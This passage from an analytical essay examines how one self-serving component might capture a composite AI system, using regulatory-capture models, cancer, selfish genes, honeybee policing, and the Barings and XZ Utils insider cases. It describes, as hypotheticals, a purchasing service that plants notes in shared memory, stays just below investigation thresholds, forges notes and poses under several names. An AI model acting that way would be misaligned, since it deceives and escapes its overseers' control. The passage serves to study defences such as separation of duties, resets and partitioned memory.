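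The company could apply this by giving one reviewer the prices of all orders and another the records of how much capacity the site uses. A captor that had won over the first reviewer would still have to get past the second. Like Drexler's case against collusion, this suggests that some kinds of disunity protect against capture. But Laffont and Martimort's reviewers would disagree because the company had given them separate things to watch. Nine services with unrelated aims offer no comparable protection, because none of them has the job of watching the purchasing service.

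The result also depends on Laffont and Martimort's assumption that regulators make only "safe" offers of collusion, which the firm will accept whatever its private characteristics are. It does not cover a regulator that risks a refusal in the hope of a better deal. AI reviewers might take such risks, especially if the company restarts them after each task and a refusal has no consequences for them.

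### Decentralisation can work either way

Bardhan and Mookherjee's *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000) compares how far a rich minority can capture local and national governments. In its model of two-party elections, local governments are easier to capture under some conditions, as Madison's argument for a large republic implies, but not under others.

Informed voters in the model choose partly by how well each party's policy serves them, while campaign spending sways the uninformed. The only lobby represents the rich, and it gives parties money in return for policies it likes. In slightly simplified notation, each party then chooses the policy that maximises

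$$b_p a_p U_p + b_m a_m U_m + b_r\,(a_r + \ell\,\chi\,G)\,U_r$$

The subscripts stand for the poor, the middle class and the rich. For each class, $b$ is its share of the population, $a$ is the share of its members who are informed, and $U$ is how well the policy serves that class. The lobby's contribution to capture, $\ell\chi G$, is the product of the share of rich people who pay into the lobby ($\ell$), the effectiveness of campaign money ($\chi$), and the party's chance of winning ($G$).

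If all voters are informed, money has no effect, $\chi$ is zero, and every voter counts equally. Otherwise, capture grows with the party's chance of winning, because the lobby has more reason to pay a likely winner. If 90% of the rich and half of the poor are informed, and $\ell\chi$ is 1, a rich voter counts for 1.4 and a poor voter for 0.5 in an even contest. For a party with a 90% chance of winning, a rich voter counts for 1.8.

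From this, Bardhan and Mookherjee derive several cases:

- If all districts are identical and swing together, and voters are as informed and the rich as organised locally as nationally, capture is the same at both levels.
- If voters know more about national politics, or the rich find it harder to organise nationally, there is more capture at the local level, as Madison expected.
- If each district also has its own unpredictable swings, local results are less certain. The lobby then has less reason to back the dominant party, and there is usually less capture locally.
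- If half the districts strongly favour one party and half the other, each local contest is one-sided while the national one is even. There is then more capture locally.

A national party can spend its whole campaign budget in the most unequal districts, where money buys the most votes. The national government can then be as captured as the most captured local one. If returns to spending diminish, it falls somewhere between the least and most captured local governments. Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that only evidence about a particular system can show whether decentralising it would help.

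The case of unpredictable swings is the most relevant to an unstable composite. If nobody knows which coder will pick up the next task, the purchasing service gains little by influencing any one of them. It can avoid this problem by leaving notes in the shared memory, much as a national party can move its money to wherever it works best. Campaign money has no effect on informed voters, and similarly, the service's notes would have little effect on coders that checked prices and usage for themselves.

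| Kind of incoherence | Why it can help a captor | Why it can hinder a captor | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | The order of votes can lead the group to plans that every member thinks worse than another | A later vote can easily reverse the result, and members that look ahead block the worst plans | Whether one component controls the list, the order and the stopping point, and whether the other parts can see beyond the current vote |
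| Scattered | No part has the job of objecting, and one offer can appeal to each part for a different reason | Parts with separate duties to watch the captor are hard to win over together | Whether the captor's goal harms the other parts, and whether any of them has the job and the information to object |
| Unstable | Being present at every decision counts for more, and a rejected proposal can come back | Gains may not last, and the captor cannot tell whom to influence | Whether gains outlast the decision that produced them, and whether a shared channel reaches every possible decision-maker |

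## What bodies, genomes and insect colonies show

The models of influence and voting show what one part can do to others that follow fixed rules, but not whether ordinary parts would act against a part that serves itself. Biologists call such action "policing" and have studied it in bodies, genomes and insect colonies. The useful questions in each case are what the self-serving part gains, what restrains it, when the restraint fails, and whether the part only extracts resources or steers the whole.

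Biologists also describe these parts as "selfish" or "cheating", although genes and cells have no intentions. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) define cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheater an advantage in survival or reproduction, and note that they do not mean an evolved strategy.

### Cancer as cheating

An animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg and normally cooperate to keep the animal alive. Aktipis and colleagues describe five foundations of this cooperation and treat cancer as its breakdown.

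| Foundation | What cooperating cells do | What tumour cells do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Divide only when the tissue needs new cells | Divide without restraint |
| Controlled cell death | Die when they are damaged or obsolete | Survive when they should die |
| Division of labour | Develop into specialised types | Lose their specialisation and form disorganised masses |
| Sharing of resources | Let oxygen and nutrients reach the whole body | Trigger the growth of blood vessels that feed the tumour |
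| Care of the surroundings | Clear waste and maintain the material between cells | Break that material down, which helps them invade |

Excess division and survival increase the number of cheating cells, so Aktipis and colleagues call them "demographic" cheating. The other three are "economic" cheating, because they change what cells consume and contribute. Every case of cancer or cancer-like growth in their review involved both. On the booking site, a purchasing service that hoards capacity cheats only economically, so it would not grow as a tumour does unless something also copied it.

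Cancer cells multiply inside the body, and several layers of defence restrain them. Cells normally need growth signals from their neighbours before they can divide, and the immune system destroys many abnormal ones. In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, the biologist Athena Aktipis describes the gene TP53 as a collector of information. When signs of damage accumulate in a cell, TP53 can halt division, start repairs or make the cell die. Many tissues also keep their dividing cells in small units, such as the pits in the lining of the intestine, which may make it hard for a mutant cell to spread beyond its own unit.

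Elephants have about 100 times as many cells as humans but do not get proportionally more cancer. They have 40 copies of the gene TP53, while humans have two, and Aktipis thinks the extra copies explain why elephants rarely get cancer. A system can therefore become very large without cheats overrunning it, as long as its defences grow too.

Mutations can disable these defences, and some defences help the tumour. Inflammation, a normal immune response, often makes tumours grow faster. Cancer cells can also supply each other with growth factors and hide each other from immune cells. Aktipis cites a study in which clumps of tumour cells in the blood were 23 to 50 times more likely than single cells to start new tumours.

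Cancer is mostly extraction, and it can end in disruption. A tumour causes nearby tissue to grow blood vessels that feed it, which is steering on a small scale, but the animal as a whole never pursues the tumour's growth. If the cancer kills the animal, the tumour normally dies too.

### How many safeguards have to fail

In the 1950s, statisticians tried to work out from death records how many things have to go wrong before a cell becomes cancerous. *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) examined deaths from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales at ages 25 to 74. For cancers of the digestive organs, the death rate rose roughly with the sixth power of age, so doubling the age multiplied the rate by about $2^6 = 64$.

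A series of rare changes would produce this pattern. Suppose a cell becomes cancerous after seven changes in a fixed order, and change $i$ occurs with a small, constant probability $p_i$ per year. The probability that all seven have happened by age $t$ is about $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_7\, t^7/7!$. The rate at which new cancers appear is the slope of that curve:

$$I(t) \approx \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_7}{6!}\; t^6$$

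With $k$ changes, the exponent is $k-1$, so a sixth power suggests seven changes. Lung, breast and several other cancers did not follow the sixth-power curve. Armitage and Doll attributed this to causes that vary over time, such as smoking and hormones.

If a composite system had seven safeguards that failed in this way, a good early record would be poor evidence of safety, because the risk would be far higher in the second year than in the first. Regular resets would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the company restores every service and safeguard from a clean copy at intervals of length $\tau$. The chance of a complete failure within one interval is proportional to $\tau^7$, and the number of intervals in a year is proportional to $1/\tau$, so the yearly risk is proportional to $\tau^6$. Resetting twice as often would cut the risk by a factor of 64. With only one safeguard, resets would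 make no difference, because the risk would not rise over time.

Which safeguard the company improves also matters. In Armitage and Doll's model, the number of cancers at any moment is proportional to the current rate of the last change. Making the last safeguard more reliable therefore reduces the risk at once, while improving the first has little effect for a long time because many cells have already passed that stage.

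The estimate of seven changes is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Armitage and Doll warned that fewer changes would give the same curve if one of them became more likely with age. They also noted that deaths from coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcers rise with age in a similar way, and doubted that all these diseases share one mechanism. Three years later they published an alternative analysis. *The two "hit" and multiple "hit" theories of carcinogenesis* (Ashley, 1969) summarised it as showing that two changes could explain the same death rates.

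In a recent reanalysis, *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, Yasui and Liu (2025) go further and conclude that one last, rare event largely determines when cancer appears. They fitted a model in which people differ in their susceptibility to cancer, and each person's risk rises for a time and then levels off. For pancreatic cancer in women, 10 or 13 changes fitted about as well as seven. They also found that after cancer in one kidney, the risk of cancer in the other stays constant for decades, whereas it should keep rising if further changes were still accumulating. A study of the pancreas found an average of 13 precancerous growths per cubic centimetre, although pancreatic cancer is rare.

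On their account, a system might look healthy even when many of its parts are one step from failure. Resetting a part would then help only if the company restores a copy that is further from failure than the part it replaces.

The comparison with software safeguards also assumes that these safeguards fail by chance and independently. But a persistent component can search for the weakest safeguard, and a single flaw in a shared language model could disable several at once.

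### Cancer as a fault in relations

Bukkuri and Adler (2024), in *Of criminals and cancer*, argue that a cell's relations with its neighbours matter as much as its genes, whereas the multistage model places the fault inside the cell. Some cancers have no known cancer-related mutations, and cancer cells injected into early mouse embryos have helped to form normal tissues and organs. In another experiment, implanted filters with pores smaller than 0.22 micrometres greatly promoted tumours, but those with pores larger than 0.45 micrometres caused none. Because pore size mattered, the experimenters suspected that the filters disrupted communication between cells.

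Bukkuri and Adler compare this with a theory from criminology that social ties discourage people from committing crimes. They built a simulation of 1,000 cells in a random network, 10% of them cancerous at the start. Each cancerous cell has a "deviance" between 0 and 1. In every round, each cell does one of two things:

1. It may mutate. A normal cell then becomes cancerous, and a cancerous one becomes more deviant.
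2. Otherwise it may interact with a random neighbour. A normal cell can kill and replace a cancerous neighbour or halve its deviance, but the cancerous cell can sometimes convert the normal one. When two cancerous cells interact, the less deviant one becomes more deviant.

Cancer stayed contained when the mutation probability was 0.05 per round but took over when it was 0.15. It also stayed contained when cells had six neighbours on average, but not when they had two. Over 2,560 runs, high mutation rates and sparse networks both favoured cancer.

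The simulation is a proof of concept, and its rules partly build in the result. Most of a cancerous cell's neighbours start out normal, and contact with a normal cell usually kills or tames it, so more ties mean more correction. In the averaging models, more ties gave a stubborn member greater reach because no other member could change it. Connections seem to protect a system only if ordinary parts can use them to correct or remove a deviant part. On the booking site, the coders can read the purchasing service's notes but cannot correct the service that writes them.

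In the simulation, a newly cancerous cell interacts with a normal neighbour with a probability of 0.9, but a fully deviant cell does so with a probability of only about 0.04. Neighbours therefore have the most opportunity to correct a cell early on, when its deviance is still mild, and rarely get the chance once it is highly deviant. This pattern may apply more widely.

### The parliament of genes

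Genes usually succeed together, because they reach the next generation only if the organism reproduces. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes the exceptions as DNA segments that can enhance their own transmission at the expense of the organism's other genes. A gene with one copy in a parent normally gets into half of that parent's eggs or sperm. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* lists elements that get into more than half and others that insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome.

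In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that a "parliament of genes" would suppress selfish genetic elements. A selfish element lowers the reproductive success of most of the other genes in the organism, so natural selection favours any gene that can suppress it. Because these other genes are far more numerous, a suppressor is likely to arise among them.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when this argument holds. They consider a selfish gene that distorts some trait of the organism by an amount $k$. The distortion gets the gene into a fraction $(1+t)/2$ of the offspring of a parent with one copy, instead of one half, but reduces the organism's number of offspring by a fraction $c_{\text{trait}}$. Both $t$ and $c_{\text{trait}}$ grow with $k$. The selfish gene spreads if

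$$c_{\text{trait}} < t\,(1-c_{\text{trait}}),$$

which means that it gains more offspring through biased transmission than it loses through harm to the organism. A suppressor elsewhere in the genome, which reduces the number of offspring by a fraction $c_{\text{sup}}$ when active, spreads if

$$c_{\text{sup}} < c_{\text{trait}}.$$

In one example, suppression reduces an organism's number of offspring by 15%. A selfish gene with $k = 0.2$ gets into about 59% of offspring and reduces their number by 8%, so it spreads and nothing stops it. With $k = 0.4$, it gets into 67% of offspring but reduces their number by 23%. A suppressor then spreads as well, and the selfish gene disappears. More damaging genes are generally more likely to trigger suppression, and they usually disappear faster too.

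Selection also tends to make selfish genes more damaging over time. Stronger versions usually outcompete weaker ones until they cross the threshold and a suppressor eliminates them. A component that can plan could avoid this. If the purchasing service could estimate how much overspending would lead the company to investigate, it could stay just below that level indefinitely.

Scott and West also asked how much distortion to expect if new selfish genes keep appearing. They call the part of the genome that benefits from a distortion the "cabal" and the rest the "commonwealth". If the cabal makes up a share $\theta$ of the genome, and new distorters and suppressors arise at rates $\rho_D$ and $\rho_S$ per gene location, the average distortion over time is approximately

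$$k\,\frac{\theta\,\rho_D}{(1-\theta)\,\rho_S}.$$

Genome size does not appear in the formula, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion. With equal rates and a cabal of 4%, roughly the share that Scott and West estimate for one cabal in human females, the average distortion is about 4% of $k$. If the cabal were one service in ten, the average distortion would be 11% of $k$. But the formula assumes that the other parts keep producing suppressors, and nothing on the booking site makes the nine bounded services produce them.

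The rest of the genome doesn't always eliminate selfish genetic elements. *Ancient gene drives* describes some that have persisted at stable frequencies, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years, without taking over the population or disappearing.

Some of these elements extract a benefit without steering the organism. One well-known element in fruit flies gains extra transmission by disrupting the development of rival sperm, but it does not change any trait of the organism to its own advantage. Scott and West discuss elements that do change a trait, for example by skewing the ratio of sons to daughters. These elements steer the organism, but only in that one trait.

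### How honeybees police each other

Honeybee workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker gains sons this way, and the colony uses food and labour to raise them. In *Worker policing in the honeybee*, Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) showed experimentally that other workers selectively remove these eggs.

Kinship gives the workers a reason to do this. Consider a particular gene in one worker. The chance that a male egg contains a copy of it is 1/2 if the egg is her own and 1/4 if it is the queen's. If the queen has mated with $n$ males who fathered equal shares of the workers, the chance for an egg from another randomly chosen worker is

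$$\frac18 + \frac{1}{4n}.$$

If the queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 3/8, compared with 1/4 to the queen's sons. With ten mates, her relatedness to her sisters' sons falls to 0.15. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so selection favours workers that remove each other's eggs and spare the queen's, even though a worker might gain by laying her own. The colony can therefore limit worker reproduction without a central enforcer or general goodwill.

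Kinship alone cannot explain why workers police one another's eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists have paid too little attention to the cost that egg-laying workers impose on the colony. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* describes a species whose workers leave worker-laid eggs alone in young colonies and begin policing only once the colony is large, although kinship has not changed. A system can therefore lack policing even when its members are able to do it.

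Bee policing is effective but imprecise. In early experiments, workers removed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen's eggs, which the experimenters had moved with forceps. When experimenters left the queen's eggs undisturbed, workers removed only 4% to 10% of them over two days. Queens replaced most of the lost eggs within three days, so workers can remove doubtful eggs with little harm to the colony. A reviewer on the booking site could be similarly strict if the coders could quickly redo rejected work.

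Few workers succeed in cheating the colony by producing sons of their own. *Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population* reports that workers produce less than 1% of the male brood in the Asian honeybee. The few that succeed get some care for their sons, and the colony otherwise functions as before.

### The Cape honeybee

Cape honeybee workers from South Africa can escape this policing. Their unfertilised eggs can develop into females, so a single worker can found a line of near-copies of herself. Some workers invade colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, where they develop active ovaries and produce queen-like chemical signals. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, the host workers then treat them as "false queens".

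*Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports that when parasitic workers invade a colony, the host queen is lost, the invaders gradually take over, and the colony eventually dies. Invasions since 1990 have destroyed thousands of colonies a year, and the infested area now covers about 275,000 square kilometres. All the parasitic workers in the host's range carry the genetic signature of a single ancestral worker. Host colonies have some resistance.

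This comes closer to capture than cancer does. The invaders take over reproduction by imitating the signal that protects the queen and her eggs. The police check only that signal, so the invaders don't need to outfight or persuade them. A purchasing service that could write notes indistinguishable from the planner's would have a similar advantage over the coders.

The takeover doesn't last within any one colony, but the clone survives by invading others. Likewise, a component that captures an AI system has less need to keep that system working if it can move to another.

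### A fungus that steers ants

The clearest case of steering comes from parasitic fungi of the *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* group, which infect carpenter ants and change their behaviour in stages. According to *The First of Us*, an infected ant first communicates less with its nestmates, then stops foraging, leaves the nest and climbs nearby vegetation. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes infected ants in a Thai rainforest that came down from canopy nests and bit into leaf veins. The fungus kills the ant there, and its spores fall to the ground, where they infect other ants.

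The colony is the main restraint on the fungus. *Specialist and Generalist Fungal Parasites Induce Distinct Biochemical Changes* explains that cleaning by the other ants prevents the fungus from developing inside the nest. This restraint fails when the infected ant's changed behaviour takes it out of the nest, away from the ants that could stop the infection.

In *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks* (2017), Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues examined how the fungus might exert this control. They imaged infected ants with an electron microscope and used a deep-learning model to identify the fungal cells, which were present throughout the body except in the brain. The cells had entered the muscle fibres and formed networks around the muscles, which suggests that the fungus acts on the body without occupying the brain.

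In *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite* (2017), David Hughes, who took part in the research, said that the fungus may still alter the ant's brain chemically, and perhaps preserves it so that the ant survives until the final bite. Other fungi do enter the brain. *Mechanisms behind the Madness* lists several that invade the nervous tissue of living flies, aphids and grasshoppers.

A captor might similarly steer a composite without controlling the component that makes the plans. If the purchasing service controlled the deployment service, it could decide which changes reached the live site while the planner kept working normally. This weakens the argument that a system without a central decision-maker has nothing to seize. But the fungus produces one fixed sequence of behaviour, once in each ant, before killing it, whereas a captor steering a website would have to adapt to new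 requests.

### How far the analogy holds

| Self-serving part | What it gains | What restrains it | When the restraint fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cell | Descendants in the body | Damage sensors, neighbours and the immune system | Several defences fail, or cells lose contact | Mostly extraction, sometimes ending in disruption |
| Selfish gene | Extra copies in offspring | Suppressors elsewhere in the genome | Suppression costs more than the harm | Extraction, or steering of one trait |
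| Egg-laying honeybee worker | Sons | Other workers | Her eggs resemble the queen's | Extraction |
| Cape honeybee invader | Near-copies of itself | Policing and host resistance | Host workers accept it as a queen | Temporary steering, then the colony's death |
| Ant fungus | Spread of its spores | Cleaning by nestmates | The ant leaves the nest | Steering of a single sequence |

The Cape honeybee and the fungus come nearest to full capture. Both enter their hosts from outside and use methods that evolved before the attack. Cancer cells start as ordinary parts of the body, go wrong by chance, and mostly take resources from the body rather than steer it. A bounded service that developed a fault would probably resemble a cancer cell more than a fungus. This comparison is less reassuring if the component can plan, because it might devise within days a method of steering that would take a parasite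 many generations to evolve.

Cancer also has no aim for what the body should do. Its cells multiply because the ones that divide faster leave more descendants. Cancer is therefore good evidence that self-serving parts can arise and do great damage in a well-defended system, but weak evidence about whether a part can steer the whole system. It is no evidence that a component that captured a system would destroy it. A purchasing service with the goal of gaining more capacity every year would have good reason to keep the booking site in business.

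Bodies also differ from AI systems in how they got their defences. Bodies with poor defences left fewer descendants, so the defences improved over many generations. Aktipis and colleagues note that some bacteria that live in groups have no known control over cheats, and that fast-growing lineages can use up the resources until the population crashes. An AI system that a company assembled from nine services last month has no such defences unless somebody builds them in. But engineers can add a defence deliberately and copy it to every system at once, which evolution cannot do.

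The most important difference between the biological cases and a composite AI system is how parts get copied. A cancer cell that takes more nutrients can use them to divide, but a purchasing service that buys more servers doesn't automatically create copies of itself. Operators decide which components to copy, and they usually copy the ones that perform well. A harmful component can therefore spread through many systems if it is useful enough or if nobody notices the harm.

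### Instructions copied between agents

Written instructions are more like the cells and genes. An agent can read a note in a shared memory, act on it and write a new version for others without an operator deciding that it should. If some versions lead agents to copy them more often, those versions will become more common, even if no agent intends this. Anderson's argument about how rogue groups form, drift and are selected relies partly on such a process.

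A simple calculation shows when a note would spread. Suppose $m$ agents read each copy, and each of them writes a new copy with probability $q$. On average, one copy then leads to

$$R = mq$$

new ones. If $R$ is below 1, the note dies out. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, a second agent took up an explicit goal in 58% of runs and an implicit one in 18%. They did not measure how often agents passed the goal on, but those figures can serve as rough values for $q$. With three readers per copy, $R$ would be 1.74 for the explicit goal and 0.54 for the implicit one. After ten rounds, a single note of the explicit kind would have led to about 250 copies in the latest round, while the implicit kind would almost certainly have vanished. With one reader per copy, both would die out.

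The company can therefore slow the spread of a harmful note by limiting how many agents read it. Giving each team of services its own memory would work somewhat like the small units that confine dividing cells. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that animals are especially prone to spreading tumours because their circulation carries cells as well as nutrients. A memory shared by all ten services similarly carries harmful notes along with useful ones. If notes never expire, every later agent may read them, and $m$ grows without limit.

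Most animals also begin each generation from a single cell. A mutation in a liver cell can kill the animal but cannot reach its offspring. Resetting agents to their original instructions gives similar protection. The company could still keep some useful experience by letting new agents inherit only notes that somebody has checked.

Heavy chemotherapy kills the sensitive cancer cells and leaves the resistant ones, much as Anderson expects clean-ups to leave the most persistent groups of agents. Some oncologists therefore give only enough treatment to keep the tumour small, so that sensitive cells survive and compete with resistant ones for resources. According to Scientific American, this kept aggressive prostate cancers under control for at least 34 months in early trials, compared with an average of about 13 months under standard treatment.

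That strategy probably doesn't suit shared memories, because harmless notes don't crowd out harmful ones the way cells crowd out other cells. Oncologists use it because they can't remove every cancer cell or give the patient a new body. An operator, however, can delete the entire memory and restore every component from a clean copy, if one exists and the harmful instructions haven't spread beyond the system.

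## Rogue insiders and captured institutions

A person inside an organisation, unlike a parasite, can devise a method of control in months and change it when circumstances change. Two unusually well-documented insiders, a trader at a London bank and a contributor to a free software project, each operated for more than two years before anyone stopped them.

### The trader who kept his own books

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. In 1992, Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of its small futures subsidiary in Singapore. He ran both the front office, which made the trades, and the back office, which recorded and settled them. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Barings had authorised him only to exploit price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which its managers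 considered low-risk. For two and a half years he also made unauthorised bets on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices.

Leeson hid his losses in an account numbered 88888. According to a 2003 court judgment on the subsidiary's claim against its auditors, summarised in Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, he had false entries made at the end of most months from February 1993 to bring the account to zero, and had them reversed the next day. He also altered the prices of authorised trades to make them look more profitable at the hidden account's expense, so some of his hidden losses were reported to London as profits.

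The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the cumulative loss was more than £20 million at the end of 1993 and more than £200 million a year later (Hansard, 1995). After an earthquake hit Kobe in January 1995, Japanese share prices fell sharply and Leeson bought more. By the time the bank collapsed on 26 February, the loss was £827 million, about three quarters of which came from the last eight weeks. Closing the remaining positions raised the loss to £927 million. The bank's recorded capital was about £350 million. The Dutch bank ING then bought its main businesses.

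Barings had received several warnings while the losses were still small enough to survive. In August 1994, its internal auditors objected to an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson's hands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995), and recommended that he give up the back office. But they also advised keeping him as long as possible for the sake of profits, as The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* reported. They accepted that he would have to stay active in both offices because the back office lacked experienced staff, and Barings left him in charge of both.

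That October, the group treasurer was due to question Leeson in Singapore, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) takes this from confidential documents prepared for the bank's administrators. The documents also show that the sum Barings could not reconcile in its books grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million in February 1995. Floor traders in Singapore knew that much of the profitable business was fictitious.

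Late in 1994, two managers complained that they couldn't get detailed answers about the Singapore office's accounts. They commissioned a report, which left the client loans unreconciled. Barings then gave the follow-up work to a regional operations director and to Leeson himself, according to The Independent. In January 1995, the Singapore exchange raised problems with account 88888, and the external auditors asked about a missing $75 million. London still sent the Singapore office $921 million between the start of January and 24 February.

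### What the inquiries found

The official British inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (July 1995), blamed Leeson's concealed trading, a serious failure of controls, and confusion among the bank's managers. Nobody in London had checked the requests for money against known trades. Managers believed they were lending clients more than £300 million, although those clients had provided only about £31 million in collateral. The credit committee never reviewed the loans. No one at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities at any time in 1994.

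The inquiry also criticised the Bank of England, which supervised Barings. In 1993 the Bank had informally relaxed Barings' duty to give notice of exposures above a quarter of its capital, and the Bank took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The inquiry couldn't establish whether this delay contributed to the collapse, what Leeson's motives were, or whether he had acted alone.

Later that year, inspectors appointed by Singapore accused two senior managers of playing down the missing $75 million and discouraging independent investigation, which both men denied. The British inquiry, which had no access to local managers or documents in Singapore, found no evidence of a cover-up. The Bank of England's *Banking Act Report 1995/96* (1996) describes the two reports as otherwise substantially similar and says neither found evidence that Leeson had taken money for himself.

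### Why the warnings did not stop him

Drexler's case against lasting conspiracies would lead one to expect an early end to Leeson's scheme. Suppose each false month-end entry had a 5% chance of alerting somebody. From February 1993 to the end of 1994 there were 23 month-ends, so he would have escaped notice throughout with probability

$$0.95^{23} \approx 0.31.$$

Several people saw that something was wrong, but the bank kept sending Leeson money. Detection protects a system only if it leads somebody to act. Leeson's persistence helped him mainly by letting him outlast each enquiry. He had to answer or evade every time, while his superiors had other work and could let the matter rest until the next meeting.

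Leeson ran both the front office and the back office at Barings in Singapore, so when London asked the back office what the front office was doing, he could supply the evidence about his own conduct. According to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*, the Singapore inspectors found that he dominated his staff and that they did as he told them. If he had held only the trading job, he would have needed a settlement clerk to join the deception every month.

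Managers' inattention was probably as important as Leeson's skill at deceiving people. The inspectors pointed out that senior managers, who said they had known nothing of account 88888 for three years, found it within hours of his disappearance. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1995), the opposition peer Lord Eatwell argued that the collapse required Leeson's trading as well as failures by both management and the Bank of England. Leeson's persistence and position would not have been enough if one person in London had reconciled the payments and had the authority to stop them.

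One part of a composite can ruin the whole without directing it, as Leeson did at Barings. He controlled the Singapore office, but the bank's corporate advisers and fund managers went on doing their own work, and replacing him would not have redirected it. He influenced the group mostly through the profits he reported. At one point, managers acknowledged that his supposed arbitrage produced more than 60% of the revenue from the bank's worldwide derivatives business. Those reported profits helped him keep his job and extract money until the losses disrupted the whole bank.

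### Separation of duties

One of the inquiry's lessons was the need for clear segregation of duties, which means that whoever starts a transaction does not also record it, pay for it or check it. Fraud then requires two people instead of one, so the principle does not rely on anyone being especially honest.

Say each of two employees has a 1% chance of being willing to commit fraud, independently of the other. If one of them does both jobs, the risk is 1%. If they divide the jobs so that a fraud needs both, it is 0.01%. But if the employer simply gives both of them the full powers of both jobs, either can commit the fraud alone, and the risk rises to

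$$1 - 0.99^2 \approx 2\%.$$

A second person therefore helps only if the work requires both people. The low figure also depends on the two being independent, which two copies of one language model would not be.

On the booking site, the purchasing service buys capacity and also writes the notes other services rely on for the amount and cost of that capacity, which is close to Leeson's double role. The company could have a separate service read the suppliers' invoices and the servers' usage records directly, compare them, and block the next order if they disagree. The power to block matters as much as the comparison, since Barings' auditors noticed the problem but could only recommend a remedy. The checking service would itself become an attractive target for a captor, and experimenters have put a deviant language-model agent in this kind of auditor's role.

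### The patient contributor

The second insider did honest work on XZ Utils for more than two years before doing any known harm. XZ Utils is a free data compression program that many Linux systems use. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox, a software engineer, reconstructed what happened from public emails and records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

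Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change in October 2021 and later sent more. In April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Tan's changes were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. An account named Dennis Ens asked whether another version of the program still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and said Tan might take on a bigger role.

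The complaints became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that nobody paid him for the work. Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand over part of it. Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes, created to make Collin give Tan more control. The accounts' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

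Tan gained control in small steps:

| Date | What Tan gained |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Collin accepts a change from Tan into the program |
| June 2022 | Collin calls Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| October 2022 | Membership of the project's online organisation |
| November 2022 | A share of incoming bug reports |
| December 2022 | Evidence of the power to add changes directly |
| March 2023 | First release published under Tan's control |
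| January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

In late February 2024, Tan published a release containing a backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers. When early users reported errors, Tan quickly published a second version and gave a misleading explanation. Tan also faced a deadline, because developers of another Linux component were removing its connection to the xz library for unrelated reasons, which would have defeated the attack. In March, new accounts with no other history urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the latest release.

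The software developer Andres Freund found the backdoor on 28 March, 33 days after the first malicious release. He discovered it inadvertently while trying to trace a technical problem (The Intercept, 2024). By then the backdoor had reached development and test versions of Debian and Fedora, another version of Linux. Freund privately warned the people responsible for these systems, then posted a public warning the next day.

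### What the contributor captured

Tan persisted in order to earn a position, whereas Leeson needed time because each month brought a new loss to conceal. Much of Tan's help seems to have been real, and Christiano expects an influence-seeking system to gain trust in the same way, by being useful. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name Tan, and it may have belonged to a team whose members changed. Only the reputation attached to the name had to persist, much as a goal can persist in a file that successive agents read.

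This is a problem for the tests that distinguish a captor from a legitimate manager. If Collin had changed the project's priorities in 2023, Tan would very likely have followed them, as a good maintainer would. A captor waiting for an opportunity passes any test that looks only at its present output. The project needed a limit on what a trusted maintainer could do alone, regardless of their record. It had two maintainers, but Tan could publish a release without Collin, so having a second maintainer increased the risk and provided no check.

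Collin was overworked, and the other accounts exploited this by making a few senders look like a dissatisfied community. In Lamport and colleagues' problem, the number of generals is fixed, and with unsigned messages the loyal ones can reach agreement only if they make up more than two thirds of the group. A traitor who can invent more generals can push the loyal share below that level. A composite system has the same weakness if any component can start new agents or write notes under several names. The planner might then count five separate complaints about a lack of computing power when all five came from the purchasing service.

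Tan came closer to capture than Leeson did. By early 2024, Tan controlled releases, handled bug reports and had altered xz to serve a hidden purpose. A different purpose would presumably have produced a different alteration, which is the test for capture. But the steering lasted only two releases, and Tan had little interest in how xz compressed files, because the program was a way to reach the many systems that used it. Tan directed nothing at that larger scale, and had only found a component that those systems used without close checks.

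### Capture without a rogue

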